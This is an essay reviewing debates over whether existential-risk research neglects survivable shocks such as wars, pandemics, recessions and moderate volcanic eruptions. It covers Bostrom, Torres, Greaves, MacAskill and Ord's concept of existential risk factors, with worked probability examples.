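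Kent took his standard of comparison from British rules on nuclear waste, which tolerated at most a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk below $10^{-15}$, and counting future generations would lower that limit to about $10^{-22}$. He conceded that critics might find such limits impossibly strict, and that a proper comparison would have to include the benefits of the research.

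Kent then generalised from the collider to other fields. He thought climate scientists and ecologists had looked too little at the small chance of a truly catastrophic outcome, and should not be "focusing only on likelier outcomes". The collider is strong evidence that clever people can mishandle a small chance of an enormous loss, but his claim about climate and ecology was more of an impression. In any case, the word "only" leaves room for studying likelier outcomes too. His own examples are the extreme outcomes of processes that also do lesser damage, and nobody can study the collapse of the global ecosystem without studying smaller ecological failures.

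### Whether the largest disasters kill the most people

Even someone who cares only about people alive today might put the extremes first, if rare and enormous disasters account for most expected deaths. That depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that an event kills more than *x* people often follows the pattern

$$P(\text{deaths} > x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

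When α is small, huge events are less rare. Suppose that the pattern holds for every event that kills between 1 million and 8 billion people. To find how much of the expected toll comes from events between sizes *a* and *b*, one multiplies each death toll by its probability and adds up the results. For any α other than 1, this gives

$$\text{share} = \frac{b^{1-\alpha} - a^{1-\alpha}}{(8 \times 10^9)^{1-\alpha} - (10^6)^{1-\alpha}}$$

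For α = 1 the powers turn into logarithms. The shares for three values of α are:

| α | Under 100 million deaths | 100 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |

A researcher who ignored every disaster that killed fewer than 100 million people would miss only a tenth of the expected deaths at 0.5, but nearly all of them at 1.5.

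Published estimates for wars and epidemics resemble the top row more than the bottom one. In a 2018 study of wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated an exponent of 1.53 for the probability of each exact size. That exponent is always one higher than the kind used in the table, so his estimate is equivalent to 0.53 there. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied major epidemics of the past 2,500 years and in 2020 reported an exponent below 1.

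This supports the scope reply, though the extrapolation is bold. Clauset counted only deaths in battle. No war has killed much more than 80 million people, so the right-hand column covers a range with no data, and the pattern could break down before that range. At α = 0.5, about 1 in 48 of the events that kill at least a million people would kill more than a billion. History contains dozens of events that killed a million people and none that killed a billion. But even if the pattern were right, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of fifty such events killed more than a billion people, and for most of history there weren't a billion people to kill.

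The same pattern also weakens the idea that great and middling disasters are separate subjects, since it covers both. A war that eventually kills 80 million people may look for its first few months like one that will kill 100,000, so it would be most useful to know why some wars keep growing. If most expected deaths come from the largest wars, research on how smaller wars escalate addresses the main source of those deaths.

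### The "mere ripples" dispute

Some critics think the arithmetic made people callous about smaller disasters. They mainly cite a 2002 passage in which Bostrom listed Chernobyl, the world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, among other disasters. He wrote that even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

Émile Torres co-wrote the history of the field that takes its title from this passage, and also wrote a short book attacking it. Torres imagines someone in front of two buttons. One saves a billion people from electrocution, and the other lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by an almost imperceptible amount. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, the second button is better if it lowers the probability by more than 1 in 10 million. Torres thinks this is a reason to reject the whole way of thinking.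 Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with Torres, extends the criticism to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

According to the passage, these disasters have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. More than 100 billion people have probably been born so far, so the Second World War killed less than 0.1% of them. That is true, but almost anything would look small as a share of everyone who ever lived.

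It also includes the historical claim that none of these disasters determined the long-term fate of the species. Bostrom's own paper contains evidence against this. It identifies the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk, and the United States built that bomb to win the Second World War. Physicists might have built one later in peacetime, but the war determined when nuclear weapons arrived and who had them first. If nuclear arsenals threaten humanity's survival, one of these disasters helped produce that threat.

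Some of Bostrom's other remarks are more damaging to the field than the famous phrase, because they concern what researchers should do. In both papers he warned against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects". In the second, he worried that new money might go to global catastrophic risks "that involve little or no existential risk", and called this a diversion. This was a deliberate policy, and it came close to advising colleagues not to study survivable shocks.

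Bostrom's defenders can also quote his warning that "endurable" does not mean acceptable and his support for epidemic control. He wrote in 2002 that peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper would be good in almost any scenario, though the remark about the drop in the ocean is a footnote to that sentence. The 2013 paper recommends building up reserves and resilience against a range of extreme events.

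Balwit accuses Torres of selectively quoting Bostrom, who described a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next line, where Bostrom says that perhaps we should view both the collapse of civilisation and existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad". Balwit adds that people who advise working on one problem can still care about others. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replied that Balwit had got "almost everything wrong".

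Balwit seems to be right about the missing line. But a researcher can find a war unimaginably bad and never study one, so the reply answers the accusation of callousness but not the accusation of neglect. Belfield concedes more. He says many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but that Ord and other later writers restated the case without the strangest assumptions. It no longer needs total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, or vast numbers of simulated people. That is a fair answer to an attack on the field's ethics, but it doesn't show that the later writers also traced more of the ways smaller disasters could lead to extinction.

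### What the reply can and cannot answer

The scope reply works best against the complaint about priorities. Someone who gives weight to future people, and thinks other institutions handle ordinary disasters well enough, can reasonably spend most of a small budget on the most extreme risks.

The reply also answers part of the complaint about foresight, since nobody should expect a specialist in asteroid impacts to predict a banking crisis. It is less convincing for someone who estimates the risk of nuclear war over the coming century. That estimate depends on how likely the nuclear powers are to fight each other at all, so failing to anticipate a conventional war that involves one of them is a failure within the subject.

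Defenders who say that survivable shocks got little attention because the field is about extinction agree with the critics about the cause. They still disagree about whether to call the result a choice or a blindness. People who set a subject aside on purpose know that it exists and can come back to it. That may be less true of students who learn the field ten years later from a reading list that omits the subject.

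The reply does not answer the charge that estimates of extinction risk leave out routes through smaller shocks. The field's purpose is to understand and reduce extinction risk, so if a financial crisis can lead to a war that leads to extinction, the crisis is part of its subject.

Bostrom nearly said this himself in 2013, when he wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through its direct benefit. A billion lives are one ten-millionth of his figure of $10^{16}$, so if a disaster that killed a billion people also raised existential risk by more than 1 in 10 million, its aftermath would do more harm than the deaths. For a shock that killed 25 million, about as many as COVID-19, the threshold would be 1 in 400 million. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic should consider the aftermath of such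 shocks more important than their death tolls.

This doesn't settle how much effort the aftermath deserves. Work on a direct danger might still reduce the risk more per dollar. The indirect effect might also be a benefit, since a frightening but survivable disaster can lead governments to prepare for worse. Bostrom thought such a disaster might eventually help the cause, though he called it the worst possible way to concentrate our minds. Researchers would have to study these shocks to find out whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

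### An unclear boundary

The field's definitions also make it hard to say which shocks lie outside its purpose. Bostrom's 2013 classification includes "permanent stagnation", a category much like the earlier "crunches". One form of it is unrecovered collapse, in which people permanently lose much of their present economic and technical capacity. Another is an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Bostrom, who had defined the subject, observed much as the critics did that most discussion until then had focused exclusively on extinction.

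Bostrom thought that survivors would probably rebuild even after a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation everywhere, and that anyone who predicted otherwise had to explain why. He offered a few possible reasons: the disaster might destroy a resource that recovery requires, the human gene pool might degenerate, or people might discover a cheap weapon that lets tiny groups wreck any civilisation that arises. Asking for an explanation is reasonable, but Bostrom had assumed recovery much more readily in 2002, when he wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan was not an existential risk because it would not thwart humanity's potential permanently. He gave no further argument, and the field's critics would want to know what happens to food, trade and the other nuclear powers afterwards.

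In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) found that the idea is less clear than its wide use suggests. She wants any definition to cover a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, if advanced civilisation never returns. One option is to call an event an existential catastrophe if it in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could then be certain at the time whether an event qualified. A pandemic from which humanity never recovered would have been an existential catastrophe from the start, even if everyone alive thought it survivable.

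Greaves is more inclined to define the term by what one could reasonably expect. In a simplified form, an event qualifies if

$$\text{expected value lost through the event} > f \times \text{expected value lost through immediate extinction}$$

where *f* is some large fraction. She suggests that it might be 90%, or 50%, and accepts that the choice is "vague or arbitrary". Imagine a war that leaves a 40% chance that civilisation never recovers, and suppose that a future without recovery is worth almost nothing. The war destroys 40% of the expected value of the future. With *f* at 50% it is not an existential catastrophe, though it would be far worse than anything in history and no one in the field would ignore it. The cut-off is useful for deciding what to call an event, and a poor guide to what to study.

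In another of Greaves's examples, a totalitarian government takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance that people overthrow it. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has hardly reduced it. She concludes that this is the wrong meaning of potential, because the takeover is plainly a disaster of the relevant kind. Similarly, saying that humanity can recover from a shock such as a collapse is uninformative without some indication of how likely recovery is.

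Her paper also draws a distinction that both sides could use, between events that increase a risk and events that reveal it. Learning that a dictatorship is permanent is terrible news, but the discovery doesn't make it permanent. Similarly, a pandemic might reveal that governments are bad at cooperating, and so make observers more pessimistic, without making cooperation any worse. Critics who say that a survivable shock increased existential risk need to show that it caused new danger. If it only exposed an existing danger, they have shown instead that earlier estimates of the risk were too low.

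### A challenge to maxipok from within

The scope reply also assumes that reducing existential risk is the best way to help the far future. William MacAskill, a longtermist philosopher at Oxford who helped to found effective altruism, questioned that assumption in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in 2025. He distinguishes between surviving and flourishing. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will be a tenth as good as it could be. Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best possible. Making the future as good as possible, with the same odds of survival, would raise it to 80%. This compares the size of the two problems but not how easy each is to solve.

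*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this point to argue against maxipok, the rule that one should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Maxipok makes sense if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, because then all that matters is which group we end up in. Bostrom thought they might, because any sufficiently good civilisation would tend to improve until it approached the best. The paper replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, and if some used their share well and others badly, the future would be neither very good nor very bad.

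A defender of maxipok can argue that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Empires and wars matter for centuries, but perhaps not for a million years. The paper replies that some arrangements may soon become permanent, mainly because an advanced AI could enforce a constitution or protect a ruler indefinitely. A setback that looks temporary could then shape the whole future. The paper's example is a dictator who at first has a hold on power for only ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and during those twenty acquires AI capable enough to make the regime permanent.

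The paper applies this argument mostly to the design of AI systems, the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of space, and it doesn't discuss pandemics or recessions as causes. The argument still seems to make survivable shocks relevant, because wars and economic crises can put dictators in power. The paper proposes that altruists work on "grand challenges", meaning events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A war between great powers could plausibly meet that standard if it decided who controlled the most advanced AI. A recession probably would not if every country recovered with the same government and alliances, even if many people lost their jobs.

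## Counting survivable shocks as risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed a way to count survivable shocks while keeping the field's focus on preventing existential catastrophe. He defined an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. An existential security factor lowers that probability, and Ord thought peace and education might be examples. Bostrom had already remarked that a disaster's indirect effect on existential risk could matter more than its death toll, but Ord suggested how to quantify such effects.

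### A method from the study of disease

Ord took the idea of risk factors from research on the global burden of disease. Researchers in that field can divide ill health by type, such as cancer and heart disease. They can also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, which includes some of both diseases because smoking contributes to each. Tse had already compared conflict between great powers to tobacco in this way in a 2018 conference talk, *Risks from great power conflicts*.

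Let *X* be an existential catastrophe during the next century and *F* a possible risk factor. On Ord's measure, the factor's contribution to existential risk is

$$\Pr(X \mid F \text{ at its present level}) - \Pr(X \mid F \text{ at its minimum})$$

Ord's main example is war between great powers, the most powerful countries of the day. He explained it to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview. If someone could press a button that made great-power war impossible, he thinks his total of 1 in 6 for existential risk over the next century would fall by something like a tenth:

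$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The total risk would drop from 16.7% to 15%. This drop can be compared with the risk from any single hazard because both have the same units. The table lists it beside some of the estimates Ord gave in the interview and in his book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses several of these estimates.

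| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Great-power war, as a risk factor | About 1 in 60 | 1.7 |
| Climate change, as a risk factor | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Nuclear war, directly | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change, directly | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
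| All natural risks together | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

On these figures, great-power war contributes about 170 times as much existential risk as asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that effective altruists tended to admire someone who worked on asteroids but to regard someone who worked on relations between China and America as "not one of my people". He thought this was a mistake, given the numbers.

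The table also shows that the war estimate is mostly a claim about how rivalry affects dangerous technology. Ord attributes only about 0.1 points of existential risk directly to nuclear war. Even if ending great-power war removed all of that risk, more than 1.5 of the 1.7 points would have to come from elsewhere, and only AI, engineered pandemics and a few other future technologies pose large enough risks to account for them. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, gives the example that countries might race to build more powerful AI and pay less attention to safety.

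Such a race could take place without a war. Ord explained the tenth by saying that countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, so his imaginary button removes much of the tension between great powers as well as the fighting. If they stayed hostile but never fought, the world might be hardly any safer than it is now. The 1.7 points are therefore weaker evidence than they seem about the aftermath of a survivable war.

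### Why contributions do not add up

The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, but only because two countries are hostile and a dangerous technology is cheap. Removing either condition would remove the whole 10%, so each factor has a contribution of 10 percentage points and the two appear to account for 20. If instead either condition were enough by itself, removing just one would achieve nothing, so each would have a contribution of zero even though removing both would eliminate the risk.

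This causes trouble for a rule Ord suggested for dividing up the world's spending. *A critique of The Precipice chapter 6 the risk landscape* quotes his rule that if risks are equally easy to reduce, or we have no idea which is easier, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. We cannot apply this rule to the table as it stands, because most of the points for great-power war also appear under AI and engineered pandemics.

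Ord was also sceptical of some popular stories about combined disasters. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He called such effects "second order". *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. If we suppose a 1 in 10 chance of such a war, and take Ord's figure of 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, the combined chance is at most 1 in 10 million. In practice it would be lower, because the asteroid would have to arrive before the world recovered.

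A survivable shock can matter more when the danger it worsens is already large. Ord thought that the strain ordinary climate change puts on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI or engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. If it raised both by that much, it would account for roughly 1.2 percentage points of risk. That is slightly above the range he had just given for climate change, which shows how loose these guesses are. Ord said that hardly anyone had challenged him on them, and he invited people to construct the scariest plausible combinations. He also said that researchers at the Cambridge centre considered climate change a much bigger risk than he did, largely because of its indirect effects.

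### Three barriers to extinction

Ord's formula gives the size of a factor's effect but doesn't explain how a survivable shock could have any effect. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers an explanation. Its three authors worked at Oxford and thank Ord for his help, so the paper is more a companion to his proposal than independent support for it.

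They divide extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, then it has to become global, and then it has to kill everyone or leave survivors who can't recover. People have a defence at each stage, which the paper calls prevention, response and resilience. Let *c* be the probability that a particular catastrophe starts, *g* the probability that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. The probability of extinction is

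$$p = c \times g \times e$$

Unlike the disaster researchers' formula of hazard times vulnerability times exposure, this is a real equation, because each term is a probability.

Some invented numbers show what a survivable shock could do. Imagine a dangerous engineered virus with a 0.1 chance of escaping, a 0.1 chance of spreading worldwide if it does, and a 0.01 chance of causing extinction if it spreads:

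$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

Now suppose that a major war comes first. Governments no longer share information about outbreaks, and people have used up their stores of food and medicine. If this doubles the last two terms, the risk becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$$

The war has quadrupled the risk without making the virus any likelier to escape. If the war has a 30% chance of happening, the average risk is

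$$0.7 \times 0.0001 + 0.3 \times 0.0004 = 0.00019$$

Without any chance of war, the risk of extinction would be 0.0001, so nearly half of the risk is due to the war. Yet an analyst who listed only the direct causes of extinction would attribute all of the risk to the virus.

Epidemiologists do the same calculation for smoking. If *q* is the share of people exposed to something harmful and *R* is how many times likelier it makes them to fall ill, the share of illness due to the exposure is

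$$\frac{q(R-1)}{1+q(R-1)}$$

With *q* at 0.3 and *R* at 4, this gives 47%, as in the example. Running the formula backwards shows that Ord's estimate is compatible with very different beliefs about how much a war raises existential risk. *Can a war cause human extinction* reports that Stephen Clare, who studied the subject for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, put the chance of a direct conflict between great powers this century at about 45%. If all of Ord's tenth came from such conflicts, each would have to raise existential risk by about a quarter, from 15% to 18.7%, which seems a fairly modest claim. But Clare put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at only about 10%. If the whole effect came from wars of that size, each would have to more than double the risk, from 15% to about 32%.

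Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their model to events well below the level of a global catastrophe. A regional war that never escalates could still make countries less willing to cooperate, which would weaken their defences against many dangers at once. Gradual changes, such as growing dependence on specialised foreign suppliers, might also matter. Their small-scale precedent is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in Tenerife in 1977. A bomb at another airport killed nobody but forced planes to divert to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the usual route to the runway. This disabled the precaution that normally kept aircraft apart, because planes had to taxi along the runway itself, and two of them collided there.

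The precedent is good evidence that a small shock can disable a safeguard, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely write case studies of diverted flights that land safely.

The paper also recommends working on whichever of *c*, *g* or *e* is easiest to halve, since halving any of them halves the risk. In the virus example, halving the chance of war from 30% to 15% would reduce the average risk from 0.00019 to 0.000145, or by about 24%, whereas halving the chance that the virus escapes would reduce it by 50%. Better laboratory security might therefore be the better choice even though the war accounts for nearly half of the danger. But preventing a war would also help against other threats, which the example leaves out because it covers only one virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it an open question whether work on specific risks or on underlying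 factors does more good.

### Do direct risks still come first?

Cremer and Kemp thought Ord had not gone far enough. *Democratising Risk* described his position as a more moderate version of Bostrom's. Ord accepted that large catastrophes deserve some resources because they can make existential catastrophe more likely, but he still separated direct risks from indirect ones and put the direct ones first. Cremer and Kemp saw this separation as another of the "neat, surgical distinctions" that nobody knows enough to make.

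Their best argument is that a risk seems direct when somebody can tell a fairly short story that ends in extinction, but the length of the story depends partly on how much the teller chooses to include. Researchers usually treat AI as one direct risk, though it could contribute to a catastrophe in many ways, some much more roundabout than others. They also usually treat nuclear war as a direct risk, though in the usual account it leads to extinction by darkening the skies and causing harvests to fail. It is hard to see why that chain is direct while one that begins with a trade war is not.

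This is a good objection to the labels but not to the measure, which doesn't depend on them. Ord's formula works for an asteroid, a war or a failing school system, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that it allows an "apples to apples" comparison between risks and risk factors. Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask how much an event would raise the overall likelihood of extinction, which is very nearly what Ord's formula calculates. They also suggested that the field should consider more of what Ord calls risk factors, so the two sides disagree less than the tone of the dispute implies.

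They still disagree about priorities, and Ord's estimates are a reason to put the direct risks first. A project that reduced the danger from AI by 1% would remove 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. One that reduced the contribution of great-power war by 1% would remove only about 0.017 points, a sixth as much. To be equally worthwhile, the second project would have to achieve six times the reduction or cost a sixth as much. Someone who doubts Ord's figure for AI will doubt this comparison too, but it doesn't require any prejudice against indirect causes.

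### When everything is a risk factor

Almost anything that strains society might make an existential catastrophe slightly more likely. A recession, a corrupt election or a shortage of good teachers could each count as a risk factor. A category this broad could let people relabel whatever they already wanted to work on as existential-risk work.

Ord anticipated this and called his own idea a "dangerous observation". He feared that the field would remain too insular if it ignored the idea, but that if it adopted the idea, it might grow much larger and lose the focus on specific, neglected problems that had made it valuable. For example, better education might well reduce existential risk, but millions of people already work on it, and one more would make very little difference.

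A risk factor's size matters more than whether a shock qualifies as one. A recession that adds a thousandth of a percentage point to existential risk is a risk factor, but researchers can still ignore it. They can only tell which shocks to ignore if someone estimates how much risk each one adds. Without those estimates, researchers can call survivable shocks risk factors and still not consider them when making decisions.

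*A critique of The Precipice chapter 6 the risk landscape* praises the concept but finds a similar gap in how Ord uses it. In its example, two people disagree about priorities. One wants to work on AI because it has the highest probability of causing a catastrophe and might give no warning. The other wants to work on nuclear war because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity more vulnerable to everything else. Ord gives several such considerations but, according to the critique, no way to combine them, so people can emphasise whichever one supports the conclusion they started with. In principle, his formula settles part of the argument by counting nuclear war's effect on other risks as part of the war's contribution to existential risk, but this only helps if the two people can agree on a number for that effect.

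### Factors that could help or harm

It is unclear whether some shocks, such as global economic stagnation, raise or lower existential risk. Ord lists stagnation among the stressors that make humanity less safe. People in a stagnant economy may compete harder over existing resources, and their governments have less to spend on protection. But stagnation could also slow the development of dangerous technologies and give people more time to make them safe. Against this second view, *Extinction of the human species* cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that growth probably makes people safer in the long run because a richer society can devote more resources to safety.

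Whether growth raises or lowers existential risk might depend on how much growth there is. Suppose the risk would be 12% with no growth, 10% at the present rate and 14% at twice the present rate. Growth is then a security factor up to some point and a risk factor beyond it. Ord's formula compares a factor's present level with its minimum, but here the minimum is not the safest level. Ord acknowledges in the book that some variables behave like this and need more careful treatment.

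*Great power conflict*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even war's long-term effects are difficult to evaluate. A war would change which states are powerful and perhaps also when and under what conditions superintelligent AI arrives, and nobody knows in advance whether those changes would be for the better.

Such doubts lower an estimate, but not necessarily to zero. If we gave a war a 60% chance of raising existential risk by 2 percentage points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 1, the expected effect would still be an increase of 0.8 points. People who invoke uncertainty to dismiss survivable shocks need to explain why the good and bad effects should cancel. There is a fairly strong case that war is harmful, because war damages cooperation and encourages states to build weapons, and most of its possible benefits require some luck. The balance is much less obvious for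 a recession.

The same problem affects security factors. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, finds that geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation help most often. But many of these are in tension. Even Australia, which appears resilient to the widest range of disasters, would depend on international trade and cooperation. A policy that made countries more self-sufficient could protect them from a collapse in trade while giving them fewer reasons to keep the peace.

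### How much weight the numbers can bear

Ord based his estimates on judgement and meant them to show the right order of magnitude. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* considers even this range too confident and suggests that some estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. According to the critique of his sixth chapter, there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and existential catastrophes give forecasters no feedback to learn from.

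Ord's estimate has the form of an epidemiological result but lacks the evidence behind one. Epidemiologists can observe millions of smokers and non-smokers and count how many of each get lung cancer. Nobody can compare a hundred worlds with great-power war to a hundred without it, so Ord's "tenth" is one philosopher's considered guess.

Other people's totals are also much lower than Ord's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a tournament in which skilled forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and specialists at 6%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, so these figures don't directly contradict Ord's. But if great-power war accounted for a tenth of the risk, its contribution would be 0.1 or 0.6 percentage points.

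Some of Ord's conclusions can hold despite errors this large. If he overestimated both the total risk and the share due to war by a factor of three, war's contribution would fall to 1 in 540, still about 18 times his figure for natural risks. His natural-risk figure is much firmer than the others, because humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. We can therefore be fairly confident that great-power war deserves more concern than asteroids, but not about how it compares with engineered pandemics or whether a financial crisis contributes 0.01 points or 0.5.

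Defenders of such estimates can fairly say that everyone who sets priorities relies on guesses. A researcher who ignores recessions has implicitly guessed that they contribute little to existential risk, and writing that guess down at least lets others dispute it.

### Estimates since 2020

Great-power war has received the most study. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) describes three routes from such conflict to catastrophe. Tension could prevent cooperation against other dangers or encourage countries to race for dangerous technology. A war could cause a catastrophe directly, or combine with another hazard to cause one.

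Clare then estimated that the chance of an extinction-level war this century was about 1%. He assumed that wars would keep breaking out at roughly their historical rate and that their death tolls would follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which he extended far beyond any war on record. *Can a war cause human extinction* also used historical data on wars, but modelled the share of the world's population killed each year instead of the number killed in each war. It estimated about one extinction in 15 trillion years, which is more than a billion times less likely than Clare's estimate. Clare objected that the paper had used an unusual measure and that, because about a third of its data comes from before 1900, it should have accounted for world wars only recently becoming possible. These objections are reasonable, but we can learn very little about extinction from a method whose answer can change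 a billionfold with the choice of curve.

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its profile *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a 40-fold range.

Even a reliable figure of this kind would not be what Ord's proposal requires, because it covers only the second of Clare's routes. The gap is clearest in the discussion of *How bad could a war get*, another of Clare's 2022 posts. A commenter had taken the question to be how much risk from conflict remained after setting aside AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, which had their own profiles. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, but if Ord is right, war does most of its damage through those dangers, so an estimate of the remaining risk omits most of what makes war a risk factor.

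*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* comes closer to Ord's measure, though it concerns technology instead of a shock. It uses the tournament's forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate how much extra mortality risk people face each year once advances in biology have begun a "time of perils". Like Ord's formula, this estimate is the difference between the risk with a factor and the risk without it. The forecasts are still judgements, but they come from many forecasters and have specific dates, and people will be able to check some of them within a few years.

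### New priorities or new vocabulary

Ord's term caught on quickly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* used his definition and his example of great-power war, and applied the idea to the AI systems of 2022. The term's spread shows that people found it useful for describing a problem, but they may have kept working on the same things as before.

There is some evidence that priorities changed for great-power war. Clare's 2021 *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge calls such conflict a risk factor, gives its effect on existential risk as the main reason for concern, and directs donors to specific funding opportunities. By 2022, 80,000 Hours rated great-power conflict a "potential highest priority area", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Great power conflict*. Both organisations advise people who might otherwise have given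 their money or careers to AI safety or biosecurity, so the change went beyond wording.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to Ord. Tse had made the comparison with tobacco before the book appeared, and growing hostility between the United States and China would have drawn attention to the subject anyway. 80,000 Hours notes that thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on war, and it particularly recommends becoming an expert in both international conflict and another of its top problems, such as AI. This fits Ord's warning against generic work, and it also means that people came to study war largely for its connection to dangers the field already worked on.

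The idea helped less with survivable shocks in general. Ord put numbers on great-power war and climate change, which were already among the most widely discussed dangers. For banking crises, food shortages and pandemics that kill less than 1% of humanity, researchers have a formula but lack the values to put in it, because they don't know how much each shock changes *g*, the chance that the next disaster spreads, and *e*, the chance that people fail to recover from it.

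## What models and history show about shocks that spread

Researchers who lack values for Ord's formula can still study how damage spreads and how people recovered from past disasters. There is fairly good evidence that moderate shocks can spread. The evidence is much weaker for the later steps in a chain of effects, and hardly anyone has estimated how likely such a chain is to reach its end.

### Moderate eruptions in crowded places

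Volcanologists grade eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8. Near the top of the scale, each step means about ten times as much erupted material. People who study global catastrophes have mostly looked at levels 7 and 8. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, an eruption of magnitude 8 could in the worst case cause an irreversible collapse or human extinction. However, *Extinction of the human species* reports that volcanologists are sceptical that any single eruption could kill everyone. It adds that newer evidence makes it unlikely that the Toba supereruption 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out humanity, as scientists once thought.

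Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that eruptions of levels 3 to 6 deserve attention too, because modern economies have concentrated shipping lanes, cables, air routes and factories in a few places near active volcanoes. In 2010 a level 4 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 money. The comparison is good evidence that location affects economic loss, but it is a poor guide to human harm, since Pinatubo killed hundreds of people and the Icelandic ash killed almost nobody.

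The paper is a short commentary with no new model. Its authors looked for places where important systems converge near volcanoes capable of moderate eruptions, and picked seven "pinch points" by judgement:

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group, beside Taipei | The port and power supply of TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced chips |
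| Chinese–North Korean border | Mount Paektu | Air routes from Seoul to Tokyo and Osaka, and shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Taal, Mayon and others | A major shipping route and at least 17 undersea cables |
| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Merapi and others | A passage that carries 40% of world trade, and busy airspace |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Cables, ports and the approach to the Suez Canal |
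| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak | Seattle's ports, and airspace in the United States and Canada |

They also drew an event tree, a diagram of how ash, mudflows or tsunamis could interrupt transport, power and communications, and how those interruptions could reach trade and finance. Some of its branches have precedents. In 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan set off undersea landslides that cut nine cables in the Luzon Strait. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and the disruption hurt financial markets but spread no further. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables.

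The largest loss estimates come from a 2018 economic study that Mani and colleagues cite. A level 6 eruption of Mount Merapi in Java could cost $2.51 trillion of world output over five years, counting only disrupted air routes, and one at Mount Rainier could cost $7.63 trillion. World output was about $86 trillion in 2018, so the Rainier figure is less than 2% of five years of world output. Both scenarios are at the top of the "moderate" range.

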